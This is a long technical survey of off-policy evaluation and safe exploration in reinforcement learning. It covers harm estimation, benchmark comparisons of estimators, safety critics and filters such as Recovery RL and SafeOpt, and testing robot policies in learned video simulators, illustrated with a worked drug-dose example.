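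They prove that the learned policy's shortfall from the best policy has three parts: the error in the estimated harm rates, an error from Q-iteration that shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and the effect of the starting guess, which shrinks with each round. If the best action is usually clearly better than the next best, the learned policy's harm also approaches that of the best policy. The best policy here is the one that maximises the penalised objective, so the theorem does not guarantee that harm stays below any particular level. The proof assumes that there are no confounders, that the value functions are linear in known features and satisfy completeness, and that the log covers all the features.

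In simulations with 1,000 individuals and 20 steps, the method's policy caused the least harm of the four compared. Li and colleagues also applied the method to records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months. With ρ = 0.5 and β = 5, its estimated harm rate was 10.9%, compared with 26.8% for a learner that ignored harm, but its average outcome was also lower, at 5.09 compared with 6.06. The behaviour policy did worse than both on each measure, with a harm rate of 38.3% and an average outcome of 3.35.

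These harm rates come from the same formula the learner used to reduce harm, so the test could not reveal a wrong copula. The reported rates for the three comparison policies are also identical at ρ = 0, 0.5 and 1, which is hard to reconcile with a formula that depends on ρ. The definition also compares only immediate outcomes, so a drug that helps this month and causes organ damage next year would lower the estimated long-term value but would not count as harmful. For an action with no records, like the high dose, the first stage has no outcomes from which to estimate a mean.

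### Average value or individual harm

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, argue for judging treatments by expected utility. In their hypothetical example, a doctor can treat latent tuberculosis with strong antibiotics, weak antibiotics or nothing, and there are six possible outcomes, ranked from death to a full cure without side effects. Strong antibiotics give at least half of patients a better outcome than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics give at least half a better outcome than strong ones would. But leaving patients untreated gives at least two thirds a better outcome than weak antibiotics would. A doctor who always switches when at least as many patients gain as lose would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, leaving most patients worse off than if they had not been treated. The rule fails because it gives a small improvement in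 side effects the same weight as avoiding death.

Ranking actions by expected utility cannot produce such a cycle, and a trial can estimate expected utility without assumptions about pairs of outcomes that are never observed together. But someone has to choose the utilities first. Sawant and Stensrud give one reasonable-looking scale that ranks strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, and another that reverses the order. Li and colleagues also avoid the cycle as long as they compare every action with the same reference. The cycle could return if each newly approved policy became the reference for the next.

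When the only outcomes are life and death and both errors count equally, the two approaches agree. The share saved minus the share killed is s − h = 0.10 in the dose example, whatever h is. They can disagree if killing a patient counts as w times as bad as failing to save one. The net benefit of the low dose is then

s − wh = 0.10 − (w − 1)h.

When h is at its maximum of 0.20, this is negative if w is above 1.5. Someone who gives deaths caused by the drug more weight than that cannot tell from the trial whether to use it.

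The average still seems the better basis for choosing between the two actions when nobody can tell in advance whom the drug would kill. Whatever the value of h, any patient offered the low dose has an 80% chance of surviving with it and a 70% chance without it. The range for h helps in deciding what to study next. If a test could identify the patients whom the low dose would kill, so that doctors could withhold it from them, survival would be 0.80 + h. That would be no improvement if h is zero, but every patient would survive if h is 0.20.

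## Testing an estimator where the answer is known

All the methods so far can estimate the value of a policy that nobody has run, but a tester cannot tell from the estimate alone whether the method works. The tester can check the method by applying it to policies whose true values are known by other means and comparing its estimates with those values.

### Three sources of known answers

In a simulator, the tester creates a log with one policy, uses it to estimate the value of another, and then checks the estimate by running the second policy or computing its value exactly. Rawat does this with an invented home-visiting programme for families. The target policy visits the neediest families 90% of the time and the others 10%. The behaviour policy visits with a probability between 20% and 60%, depending on need, so both actions always have support. Rawat applies seven estimators to the same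 logs, in 500 repetitions and with episodes of 4 to 64 steps. A simulator can also include actions missing from the log, but its programmers choose the effects of those actions. ICU-Sepsis, for example, uses invented results for rare treatments.

Comparing estimates with the results of policies that somebody later ran avoids this problem. However, *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan, Rao and colleagues, 2019) describes such comparisons as costly and often infeasible in the real world. The sample is also biased, because organisations mostly run policies that already looked good. To show that an estimator overrated a dangerous policy, someone has to run that policy and let it cause harm.

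Some logs mix several behaviour policies. The tester can hide the records of one policy, estimate its value from the rest, and compare the estimate with the hidden policy's recorded returns. In the dose example, the tester could hide the 400 low-dose patients and use a pharmacological model to predict their survival from the other 600. A model that predicts 80% passes this test, but only for the first dose step, and the drug may become toxic at the second. The hidden actions are also ones that somebody was willing to take, so they are probably milder than the ones nobody took.

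### Measures that disagree

Testers commonly use four measures:

- Absolute error is the distance between the estimate and the true value.
- Rank correlation compares the estimated order of the policies with the true order. It is 1 if they match and −1 if one reverses the other.
- Regret@k is the value of the best policy minus the value of the best one among the k policies with the highest estimates.
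- Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. For 95% intervals, it should be 95%.

Suppose the high dose kills everyone. A tester tries three estimators on the proposed policy and on four policies that give some patients the low dose and the rest no drug.

| Policy | True survival | Estimator X | Estimator Y | Estimator Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low dose for everyone | 80% | 68% | 80% | 75% |
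| Low dose for 80% | 78% | 66% | 78% | 76% |
| Low dose for 60% | 76% | 64% | 76% | 77% |
| Low dose for 40% (existing policy) | 74% | 62% | 74% | 78% |
| Half low dose, half high dose | 40% | 28% | 79% | 41% |

| Measure | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, in points | 12 | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Regret@1, in points | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Intervals of ±5 points that contain the truth | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

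Z does best on error and coverage, X does best on rank correlation, and X and Y tie on regret. Y is the dangerous one because it gives second place to a policy that kills 60% of patients. If the tester added 15 ordinary policies that Y estimates perfectly, Y's mean error would fall to about two points and its coverage would rise to 95%, the expected rate for 95% intervals, but the one policy its intervals missed would still be the lethal one.

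*GrowthHacker* (2025) calls mean squared error the standard measure. It gives large errors more weight but treats overestimates and underestimates alike. Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) chose absolute error in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* to reduce the effect of outliers. That is sensible for comparing algorithms, but in a safety test the outlier is the policy that matters most. The test should also report the largest overestimate, which is 39 points for Y and 4 for Z.

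A perfect ranking is not enough either. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that judging the cost and danger of deployment may require an absolute measure of a policy's quality. If a hospital compared X's estimate of 68% for the best policy with the 74% it already achieves, it would keep its existing policy and miss a six-point improvement.

### Scoring the policies that people would run

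In practice, an estimate often serves to draw up a shortlist for live trials. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, score an estimator by what would happen in those trials:

SharpeRatio@k = (true value of the best policy on the shortlist − value of the behaviour policy) / (standard deviation of the true values on the shortlist)

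The shortlist holds the k policies with the highest estimates, and the behaviour policy is one of the candidates. The idea comes from finance, where the Sharpe ratio divides an investment's gain by its volatility.

With k = 3, X shortlists policies worth 80%, 78% and 76%. The gain is 6 points, the standard deviation is 1.6, and the score is 3.7. Y's shortlist has the same best policy but also includes the lethal one, which raises the standard deviation to 18.4 and lowers the score to 0.33. Z scores 2.4. Kiyohara and colleagues give a similar example in which two estimators have the same squared error, rank correlation and regret, although one underrates good policies and the other overrates bad ones.

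They then compared five types of estimator on seven control tasks, with ten candidate policies and ten repetitions per task. The estimator that scored best on SharpeRatio@5 differed from the one that scored best on rank correlation in 36 of the 70 trials, on squared error in 42 and on regret in 59. On the mountain-car task, an estimator based on visit ratios scored best on both squared error and regret, but it was among the worst once the shortlist had more than three policies.

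The score has its own flaws as a safety measure. The standard deviation penalises unusually good policies as well as bad ones. A shortlist of policies worth 98%, 76% and 74% would score only 2.2, less than X, although none of them does worse than the existing policy. In another example in the paper, choosing policies at random scores higher than using a conservative estimator when the behaviour policy is already very good, because random choice is more likely to find something better. That may suit an advertiser, but a hospital with a good existing treatment would want the opposite. The lowest true value on the shortlist, which is 76% for X and 40% for Y, is a simpler warning.

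### Which estimators won in 2021

Two large comparisons from 2021 shaped later work. In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues tested 33 estimators in eight environments. The estimators were four kinds of importance weighting, eight direct methods (which fit a value function, a dynamics model or visit ratios) and 21 hybrids, which correct a direct method with weights, as the doubly robust estimator does.

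The environments were a small graph, a version of it that hid part of the state, a grid world, the same grid shown as an image, three versions of mountain car, and the Atari racing game Enduro. Episodes lasted from 2 to 1,000 steps. Besides episode length, the team varied how often rewards arrived, how random the environment was, how far the two policies differed, whether the behaviour policy was known, and whether the fitted functions could represent the truth. They took the average of 10,000 runs of each target policy as its true value.

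No estimator was best in every condition. The most successful was MAGIC, which blends doubly robust and direct estimates, using fitted Q evaluation for the direct part. It came within 10% of the best result in 30% of conditions, compared with 23.7% for fitted Q evaluation alone and 19% for a visit-ratio method. The team turned the results into a decision guide based on five questions.

| Question | What the experiments found |
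|---|---|
| Can the fitted functions represent the truth? | If the state leaves out information, hybrids do much better than direct methods. With neural networks and little data, direct methods are very competitive. |
| Are the episodes long? | Weighting becomes very inaccurate; visit ratios hold up much better. |
| Do the policies differ a lot? | Fitted Q evaluation and visit ratios are best with little data, and a multi-step version of fitted Q evaluation is better with more. |
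| Is the behaviour policy unknown? | Hybrids can do worse than direct methods until the log is large enough to estimate it well. |
| Is the environment random? | All methods need more data, and hybrids suffer most. |

Some results contradicted common beliefs. From a baseline of short episodes and similar policies, lengthening the episodes made estimates ten times less accurate, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policies made them 100 times less accurate. Dynamics models did well in small environments with plenty of data but were among the worst direct methods when the inputs were images. On Enduro, no direct method convincingly beat the plain average of the logged returns, which does not depend on the target policy.

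Voloshin and colleagues admit that the guide is hard to apply, because an evaluator often can't tell how badly a model fits or how much data is enough. The guide also doesn't cover untried actions, because every behaviour policy in the study had some chance of taking any action the target policy could take. They leave missing coverage and confounding to future benchmarks.

The Deep OPE benchmark by Fu and colleagues comes closer to the problem. Its tasks are mostly simulated robots with continuous actions, and each has 10 to 96 target policies. The researchers ran every policy for at least 1,000 episodes to find its value. In the first half of the benchmark, the logs come from learners that explored widely during training, and the target policies were trained on those logs. In the second half, the logs come from sources such as random movement and human demonstrations, while the target policies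 were trained separately and may act quite differently from the logged behavior.

The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first half and 0.25 in the second. Fitted Q evaluation and dynamics models clearly beat the weighting methods on every measure in the first half. In the second half, one version of fitted Q evaluation had the lowest error and regret, but importance sampling and doubly robust estimation ranked the policies better. The success of dynamics models seems to contradict Voloshin and colleagues. A likely reason is that these models had broad data and worked from joint positions and speeds rather than images.

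The two leading methods also failed in different ways. On tasks where the dynamics model did badly, it gave all the policies similar values. Where fitted Q evaluation did badly, it severely overrated poor policies. Overrating poor policies is much more dangerous, and a tester who looked only at average error could miss it.

### What has changed since

Dynamics models have a poor reputation on long tasks, which now looks out of date. *STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic data in small steps, to generate short stretches of an episode. It then joins these end to end, so errors have fewer chances to build up than in a step-by-step rollout. The method also steers each stretch towards the target policy's actions and away from the behaviour policy's. Goli and colleagues report substantially better error, rank correlation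 and regret than earlier estimators on standard control tasks, including data from the harder half of Deep OPE. However, they found that steering at full strength can push the generated episodes so far from the log that they become physically impossible. They therefore usually weaken the push away from the behaviour policy, which suggests that the method still depends on the target policy staying fairly close to the log.

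Fitted Q evaluation still does poorly on harder problems. In *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) trained 60 versions of it for each of 220 combinations of task, log and target policy. On the harder half of these combinations, the average error was about 0.6 of the gap between the best and worst policies' values, even when the best available methods were used to choose among the versions. Always guessing halfway between those two values would give an error of at most 0.5 of the gap.

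Researchers who cannot run their policies often report several estimators. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) uses four: model rollouts, fitted Q evaluation, weighted importance sampling and weighted doubly robust estimation. Disagreement among them is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because all four use the same log and the weighted doubly robust estimator includes fitted Q evaluation. The study also mixes 5% uniformly random action into its estimate of the clinicians' policy. This keeps the importance weights finite, but it can hide cases where clinicians never took the action being evaluated.

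### Choosing an estimator from the same log

Off-policy evaluation can help to choose a learner's settings, such as the size of a network or the length of training. But fitted Q evaluation and dynamics models also have settings that someone must choose, which Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call a chicken-and-egg problem in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*. Ordinary machine learning avoids this problem by checking predictions against held-out records. That doesn't work here because the quantity to predict is the target policy's expected return, and the log contains no runs of that policy.

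The obvious substitute is to check whether a value function agrees with itself from one step to the next. For each held-out record, the mismatch is

m = Q(s,a) − r − γQ(s′,π),

where Q(s′,π) is the average value of the target policy's actions in the next state. It is tempting to choose the function with the smallest average m², but this can reject the right one. Suppose a treatment sends half the patients to a ward where everyone survives and half to a ward where everyone dies. The true values are 0.5 for the treatment and 1 and 0 for the wards. With γ = 1, the true function has m² = 0.25 at the first step and 0 at the second. A wrong function that values the wards at 0.75 and 0.25 has m² = 0.0625 at each step, or 0.125 in total. It looks twice as good because squaring penalises the true function for chance.

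Without squaring, the chance part averages out. For the true function, m averages zero in every state, so it still averages zero after multiplication by any function of the state and action. Liu and colleagues use the candidates themselves as multipliers, in a method called LSTD-Tournament:

score of Qᵢ = the largest value, over all candidates j, of | average of Qⱼ(s,a) × mᵢ |

The lowest score wins. In the ward example, the true function scores 0 and the wrong one 0.125 per episode.

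The team built versions of Hopper that differed in gravity or in the amount of random noise. They treated one version as reality and had each selection method choose among 15 versions using 3,200 recorded steps. The tournament was the most reliable method overall. Most methods got worse as the team replaced records from the target policy with records from a very different policy. The theory behind the tournament also assumes that one of the candidate versions matches reality exactly.

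Van der Laan and colleagues drop that assumption. They multiply the mismatch by the difference between two candidates, Qᵢ − Qⱼ, which equals the error of Qᵢ whenever Qⱼ is right. They also subtract a penalty that limits the influence of bad comparisons. Their guarantee is relative to the best candidate, so it is of little use if all the candidates are bad. On the main Hopper tests, the average error in the policy's value was 1.78, compared with 6.75 for the squared mismatch. With poor coverage, the errors rose to 5.26 and 12.02. A second version of the method reweights the records towards the target policy, which removes one condition on the data but requires an estimate of the visit ratios. That estimate has its own settings, so the team added another tournament to choose the estimate.

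Such a contest cannot determine the value of the high dose, because the three curves that predicted 90%, 70% and 20% survival on that dose would get identical scores. Van der Laan and colleagues' algorithm breaks ties by taking the first candidate on the list, so the estimate would depend on the order of the list.

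## Deciding during learning whether a proposed action may run

A learner that acts while it learns may have to assess many actions a second, whereas a person evaluating a policy from a log can take weeks. The usual design puts a safety filter between the policy and the environment. The policy proposes an action, and the filter estimates its risk and either allows it, replaces it with a safer one, or blocks it.

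### A critic and a second policy

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, divide the work between two policies. The task policy pursues only reward, and the recovery policy tries only to reduce risk. A safety critic determines which of them acts. It estimates

Q_risk(s,a) = c + (1 − c) × γ_risk × (average of Q_risk(s′,a′)),

where c is 1 if the state s is itself a violation, such as contact with an obstacle, and 0 otherwise. The next state is s′ and the next action is a′. Episodes end at the first violation, so with γ_risk = 1 this is the probability that the episode will ever contain one. With a smaller γ_risk, a violation k steps ahead counts for only γ_risk to the power k.

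The equation is a version of the one behind fitted Q evaluation, with violations in place of rewards, so extrapolation error affects the critic too. The team trains two critics and uses the higher estimate, which is a mild form of pessimism.

The method works as follows:

1. Before the robot starts on its task, fit the critic and the recovery policy to records that include violations.
2. Let the task policy propose an action.
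3. If Q_risk is at most a threshold ε, run the proposed action. Otherwise, run the recovery policy's action.
4. Store the result twice. The critic's log gets the action that ran, and the task policy's log gets the action it proposed.
5. Update the critic and both policies, then return to step 2.

The relabelling in step 4 lets the task policy learn from proposals that the recovery policy overrides. Suppose the task policy proposes driving forward near a wall and the recovery policy reverses instead. The task policy's log records "forward", followed by a state farther from the goal, so the task policy learns that proposing "forward" there gains nothing. If the log recorded "reverse", the task policy would learn nothing about its own proposal and might repeat it indefinitely. In the team's tests, the learner rarely completed the block-lifting task without relabelling.

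The threshold ε is harder to interpret than a plain probability because it applies to a discounted risk estimate. One navigation task used γ_risk = 0.8 and ε = 0.3. With these values, even a perfect critic would permit an action that makes a crash certain six steps later, because 0.8⁶ is about 0.26, which is below the threshold. The estimate already accounts for the recovery policy's help, so by the time the risk passes 0.3, that policy can no longer prevent the crash.

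### Where the critic's violations came from

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method in six simulated domains and on a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot. Two domains involved steering past obstacles, and two were mazes, one of which the learner saw only through images. In the other two, a gripper had to lift a red block without toppling any block, and in one of these another arm moved through the workspace. The surgical robot had to use images from an overhead camera to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles.

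| Domain | Records before learning | Records with violations | Later violations with recovery already active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | almost no violations |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | almost no violations |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83% to 86% |
| Maze from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 58% to 72% |
| Block lifting | 20,000 | 363 | 95% to 98% |
| Block lifting with moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 27% to 55% |
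| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 0% |

The team collected these records by deliberately steering the surgical robot towards its nearest obstacle, and by adding noise to the gripper's movements near the blocks to make them topple. This is reasonable when a violation means touching a piece of plastic under supervision, but nobody could prepare a critic for the high dose this way. Leaving out the early records made the results much worse, whereas leaving out later updates to the critic and recovery policy did much less damage. For block lifting, 1,000 early records were enough, which would include about 18 violations at the same rate.

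In the Recovery RL experiments, each method's score was its number of successes plus one, divided by its number of violations plus one. In simulation, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the best of five earlier methods, most of which used the same critic to train a single policy for both reward and safety. On a surgical robot, it scored about three times as high as the better of two alternatives, with three runs of each method. Because the score is a ratio, a high score doesn't mean that the number of violations was acceptable.

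The last column of the table shows that in most of the simulated domains where violations occurred, the critic had usually detected the danger but the recovery policy had failed to avert it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest using the critic to alert a human at that point. On the surgical robot, however, recovery was never active when a violation occurred, so a human relying on these alerts would have missed every violation.

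### Imagining the next few steps

A dynamics model can predict a violation that has never happened if an engineer can specify which states are unsafe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) give the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but can no longer stop in time. They call such a state irrecoverable, and assume that every irrecoverable state leads to a violation within H steps whatever the agent does. For the car, H depends on how long it takes to stop.

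In their method, an unsafe state is a trap that costs C at every step from then on. An unsafe action can earn at most r_max per step for H steps before the penalty starts, while a learner that stays safe earns at least r_min per step forever. The safe action therefore has the higher value if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the penalty C must exceed 0.106 per step, or 10.6 in total after discounting. With H = 100, the required total rises to 173, because the penalty comes later and discounting shrinks it more.

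The guarantee also requires that outcomes involve no chance and that the model predict a set of possible next states that always includes the true one. The learner plans for the worst state in each set. If any action has a worst-case value of at least r_min/(1 − γ), the action with the highest worst-case value is safe. The guarantee is weakest for the actions with the fewest records, because in an unfamiliar state the set may have to be very large to be sure of including the true next state. Every action's worst-case value may then fall below the threshold, in which case the guarantee does not apply.

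The algorithm that Thomas and colleagues tested departs from these conditions, so the proof of zero violations does not apply to it. Its ensemble may miss the true next state, and it averages over the models because planning for the worst one seemed to hinder exploration. It also begins with random actions. The tests used four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a "cheetah" that must not touch the ground with its head, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. Rollouts lasted ten steps. Over five runs per robot, the algorithm earned returns similar to or better than those of four methods without a dynamics model, including a version of Recovery RL, with a fraction of their violations (falls). Raising C reduced violations further but slowed learning.

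### Growing a safe set outward

If even one violation is too many, the learner can start from actions known to be safe and move away from them gradually. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced an algorithm for this called SafeOpt. The user supplies at least one safe setting and a minimum acceptable outcome h. An untried setting x′ joins the safe set if some setting x already in it satisfies

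ℓ(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h,

where ℓ(x) is the lower confidence bound on the outcome at x and L is a Lipschitz limit. The bounds come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outcome at one setting from results at similar settings and becomes less certain farther from them. SafeOpt considers only safe settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, and tries the most uncertain of these.

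In the dose example, suppose h is the existing survival rate of 74% and survival changes by at most 20 percentage points per dose step. Ignoring sampling error, survival of 80% on the low dose makes every dose up to 1.3 safe. If survival at 1.3 turns out to be 82%, the safe set extends to 1.7, but if it is 76%, only to 1.4. Estimating the 82% to within two percentage points would take about 1,400 patients, and the lower bound of 80% would then extend the safe set only to 1.6.

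Sui and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, every setting SafeOpt tries is safe and SafeOpt eventually finds a setting close to the best it can reach. It cannot cross a harmful region to reach a better setting on the other side. The proof assumes limits on how irregular the outcome function can be, and, as with L, the data cannot confirm these limits.

The original tests concerned film recommendations and spinal cord stimulation. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) adapted the method to a four-rotor drone. It dropped L, which is hard to choose, and relied on the Gaussian process's confidence bounds instead. A follow-up, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016), allowed several safety limits at once. On a real Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, the algorithm tuned two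 controller settings over 30 trials of a one-metre move, and no trial fell below the safety threshold.

In the same study, the team first defined safety for a different controller only by how closely the drone followed its target position. This measure favoured aggressive settings that amplified sensor noise, and the team stopped after the first serious crash. They then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the drone's rotation, keeping the mathematics much the same, and the algorithm stopped expanding the safe set before breaking that limit. In a later test, the algorithm found settings that let the drone fly a circle at 1.8 metres per second instead of 1, while staying within its limits on rotation and tracking error.

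These experiments evaluated each controller over a whole flight. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) extend the idea to individual states and actions. They use a Lyapunov function, a quantity, such as energy, that must fall at every step if the system is returning to rest. If the model's upper bound on this quantity falls at every state in a region, the system will probably never leave the region. From a state in the region, the learner can then try any action whose upper bound places the next state inside the region, and use the result to enlarge it.

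The method was tested only on a simulated pendulum that the controller had to keep upright. The starting model underestimated the pendulum's mass and left out friction. After 50 measurements, the safe region was considerably larger and the pendulum had never fallen. The method has to check a grid of states, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. It also needs an initial policy that is safe in at least a small region.

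### Learning from actions a human blocked

In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched a learner play Atari games for four hours and blocked actions that would lead to a catastrophe. A second program learned to imitate the person's decisions, which reduced the human work.

When the catastrophes were simple, the scheme prevented all of them without affecting what the learner learned. An ordinary reinforcement learner failed because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on newer data. A separate blocker avoids this problem because it does not depend on the learner's memory of past catastrophes.

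Saunders and colleagues conclude that their implementation would need an infeasible amount of human labour in harder environments. For example, if one proposal in 10,000 is dangerous, the learner makes ten proposals a second and the blocker needs 1,000 dangerous examples, someone has to watch for about 280 hours. Making the learner safer before oversight starts makes these examples even rarer. A blocked action also has no recorded outcome, so the blocker learns what the person believed about it. If the person wrongly thinks a dose is lethal, or harmless, the blocker will copy the mistake.

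### False alarms that persist

Any filter that refuses actions gets no outcomes from the actions it refuses, so it may never correct an overestimate of their risk. Suppose a drug causes harm 1% of the time, and a filter refuses any drug whose observed rate of harm exceeds 5%. There is a 17% chance that harm occurs in at least one of the first 19 uses, which raises the observed rate above 5%, and then nobody takes the drug again. If a drug with a true risk of 10% happens to cause little harm at first, people keep taking it, and the harm they record eventually corrects the estimate.

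Relabelling can reinforce a false alarm. In the task policy's log, proposing the refused action leads only to recovery, so the task policy stops proposing it. Even if the critic later revises its estimate, the task policy would have to rediscover the action.

A strict filter can also stop the learner from learning anything. If it replaces many different proposals with the same action, they all have the same result. In one stalled training run in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the filter replaced 55% of the range of possible actions with a single action. The learned value varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run, so the policy had no direction in which to improve. To prevent this, the paper adds a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposal and the nearest permitted action. With this penalty and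 a critic trained on the proposed actions, no run stalled. But the penalty also steers the learner away from actions that the filter refuses by mistake.

A safety filter preserves more information when it makes smaller changes to the proposed action. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) searches for the action closest to the proposal that its critic accepts, and uses a fallback policy only if the search fails. This produces records of actions close to the refused one, which may help correct the critic's estimate of it. SafeOpt goes further by choosing some trials because they could show that untried settings are safe. Both approaches work only if similar actions have similar results. Otherwise, someone has to review the refused actions or test them where failure does no harm.

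### Small risks that add up

A filter can also be accurate about every action and still permit too much risk overall. If a learner takes 1,000 permitted steps, each with an independent 0.1% risk of a violation, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%.

To keep that chance below 5%, the risk at each step must be no more than about 0.005%. Establishing with 95% confidence that the risk is this low would take some 58,000 steps without a violation, according to the formula that Carter and Woolson derive for harmless tries.

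A safety critic estimates risk beyond the current step, but discounting gives later crashes less weight. With γ_risk = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, a perfect critic would permit a 10% chance of a crash at every step, because the discounted risk is 0.29, just below ε. Over 20 steps, the chance of a crash would be 88%. Removing the discount solves this within an episode, but the risk still accumulates across episodes.

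The same issue affects confidence bounds. SafeOpt's theory covers the whole series of trials, but the drone experiments used simpler bounds of two standard deviations. Berkenkamp and colleagues say these roughly limit the risk of each trial separately. If the errors are normally distributed, a setting exactly at the limit has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. Thirty such settings with independent errors would have a 50% chance of including an unsafe one. Many of the 30 settings in the drone test were well inside the limit, so the actual risk was probably much lower.

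A better approach is to set a risk budget for all of learning and divide it among the steps. The learner must then be more cautious at each step if more steps are planned, or stop exploring once it has used up the budget.

### Filters in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems still combine a task policy with a critic and a fallback. In *FAITH* (2026), the task policy learns from reward alone, as in Recovery RL, while a backup policy supplies low-harm actions for training the critic. If no action meets the safety condition, the filter prioritizes reducing harm. The method does not require known dynamics, but discounting and fitting errors can distort the critic's practical estimate, so it cannot serve as a formal certificate.

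*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains an ensemble of critics to predict whether a walking robot will fall within a short period. The method combines their predictions conservatively, by averaging over the worst cases, and changes the proposed action as little as possible. In simulation, a four-legged robot had fewer catastrophic failures under noise, pushes and changes of terrain, and its returns remained competitive.

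One filter in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) simulates the proposed action followed by a series of fallback actions, and permits the proposed action only if the simulation reaches a known safe state. With this filter, a simulated car had no violations during training. A filter based on a learned critic made violations much less frequent but did not eliminate them. The first filter did better because it could correctly simulate the consequences of an action.

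In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and Siu (2026) prove that, with high probability, violations of the safety limit throughout training stay below the estimator's bias plus a term that shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. If the starting policy is unsafe, its violations decline to that level. Progress on real robots has mostly come without letting them learn from their own dangerous mistakes. Mestres and colleagues likewise trained their policies in simulation, then transferred them without further training to a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone, which flew between waypoints without collisions.

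*SafeExplorer* (2026) is meant for training on physical robots, but its tests are also in simulation. A recovery controller made a simulated four-legged robot fall less often during training. The controller can fail and relies on a hand-designed safe region, so the method does not replace emergency stops or human supervision.

Robots now learn by trial in the real world, sometimes without a learned filter. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses geometric rules instead of a safety shield to keep a robot safe, and replays successful parts of a human demonstration when the robot gets stuck. Such rules work when people can describe the danger as a region of space. A rule that keeps an arm away from a table requires no estimate of how much harm a collision would do, but it can't be used to predict whether an untried movement inside the permitted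 region will break the object in the robot's hand.

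## Testing robots and vehicles in simulated worlds

A simulator can show whether a robot's new movement might break the glass in its gripper, without risking a real glass. The policy receives a simulated camera image and chooses the robot's next movements. The simulator generates the images that would follow, and the policy responds to those. At the end, a person or a program judges the outcome. This is a rollout in a dynamics model, except that the states are usually images.

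### What each kind of simulator gets wrong

A physics simulator calculates motion from equations and a hand-built description of each object. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, list the main difficulties: someone has to build a digital model of every object, such as a laptop or a pair of scissors, soft objects and people are hard to simulate accurately, and making the images resemble those from a real camera can take months. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, add that friction and material properties are hard to identify from images. If an engineer sets the friction too high, a cup that would slip in reality will stay in the gripper in every simulated run.

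A learned video model predicts the next frames from patterns in its training videos, so nobody has to build the simulated objects, but no equation stops it from making an object appear from nowhere. Wang and colleagues warn that a video can look plausible even when it shows contact between objects incorrectly. As in any rollout, errors can also build up from step to step, and the simulation lemma bounds them only if the model is accurate wherever the policy goes.

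### The Veo study

Choromanski and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a video model could replace some trials on a real robot. They started from Veo 2, which generates video from text, and trained it further on recordings of many robot tasks. The resulting model is action-conditioned, meaning that it takes the current image and a sequence of future robot poses and predicts the images that would follow. It generates views from four cameras together, because one camera may not see what the gripper is touching.

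The team evaluated eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on a two-armed robot. The evaluation covered five tasks, such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typing errors or were in another language. Each simulated episode lasted eight seconds, and people scored it as a success or a failure. The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

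Two measures summarise the agreement. One is the Pearson correlation between predicted and real success rates. The other, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), measures how serious the ranking mistakes are:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|, counting only pairs that the model puts in the wrong order.

Here n is the number of policies and Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i. If the model ranks a policy with a real success rate of 60% above one with a rate of 80%, the MMRV for that pair is 0.20. A perfect ranking has an MMRV of 0.

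The video model ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones. However, the predicted rates were lower than the real ones, which neither the MMRV nor the correlation penalises. For example, if three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 40% of the time and the model predicts 40%, 30% and 20%, the MMRV is 0 and the correlation is 1.

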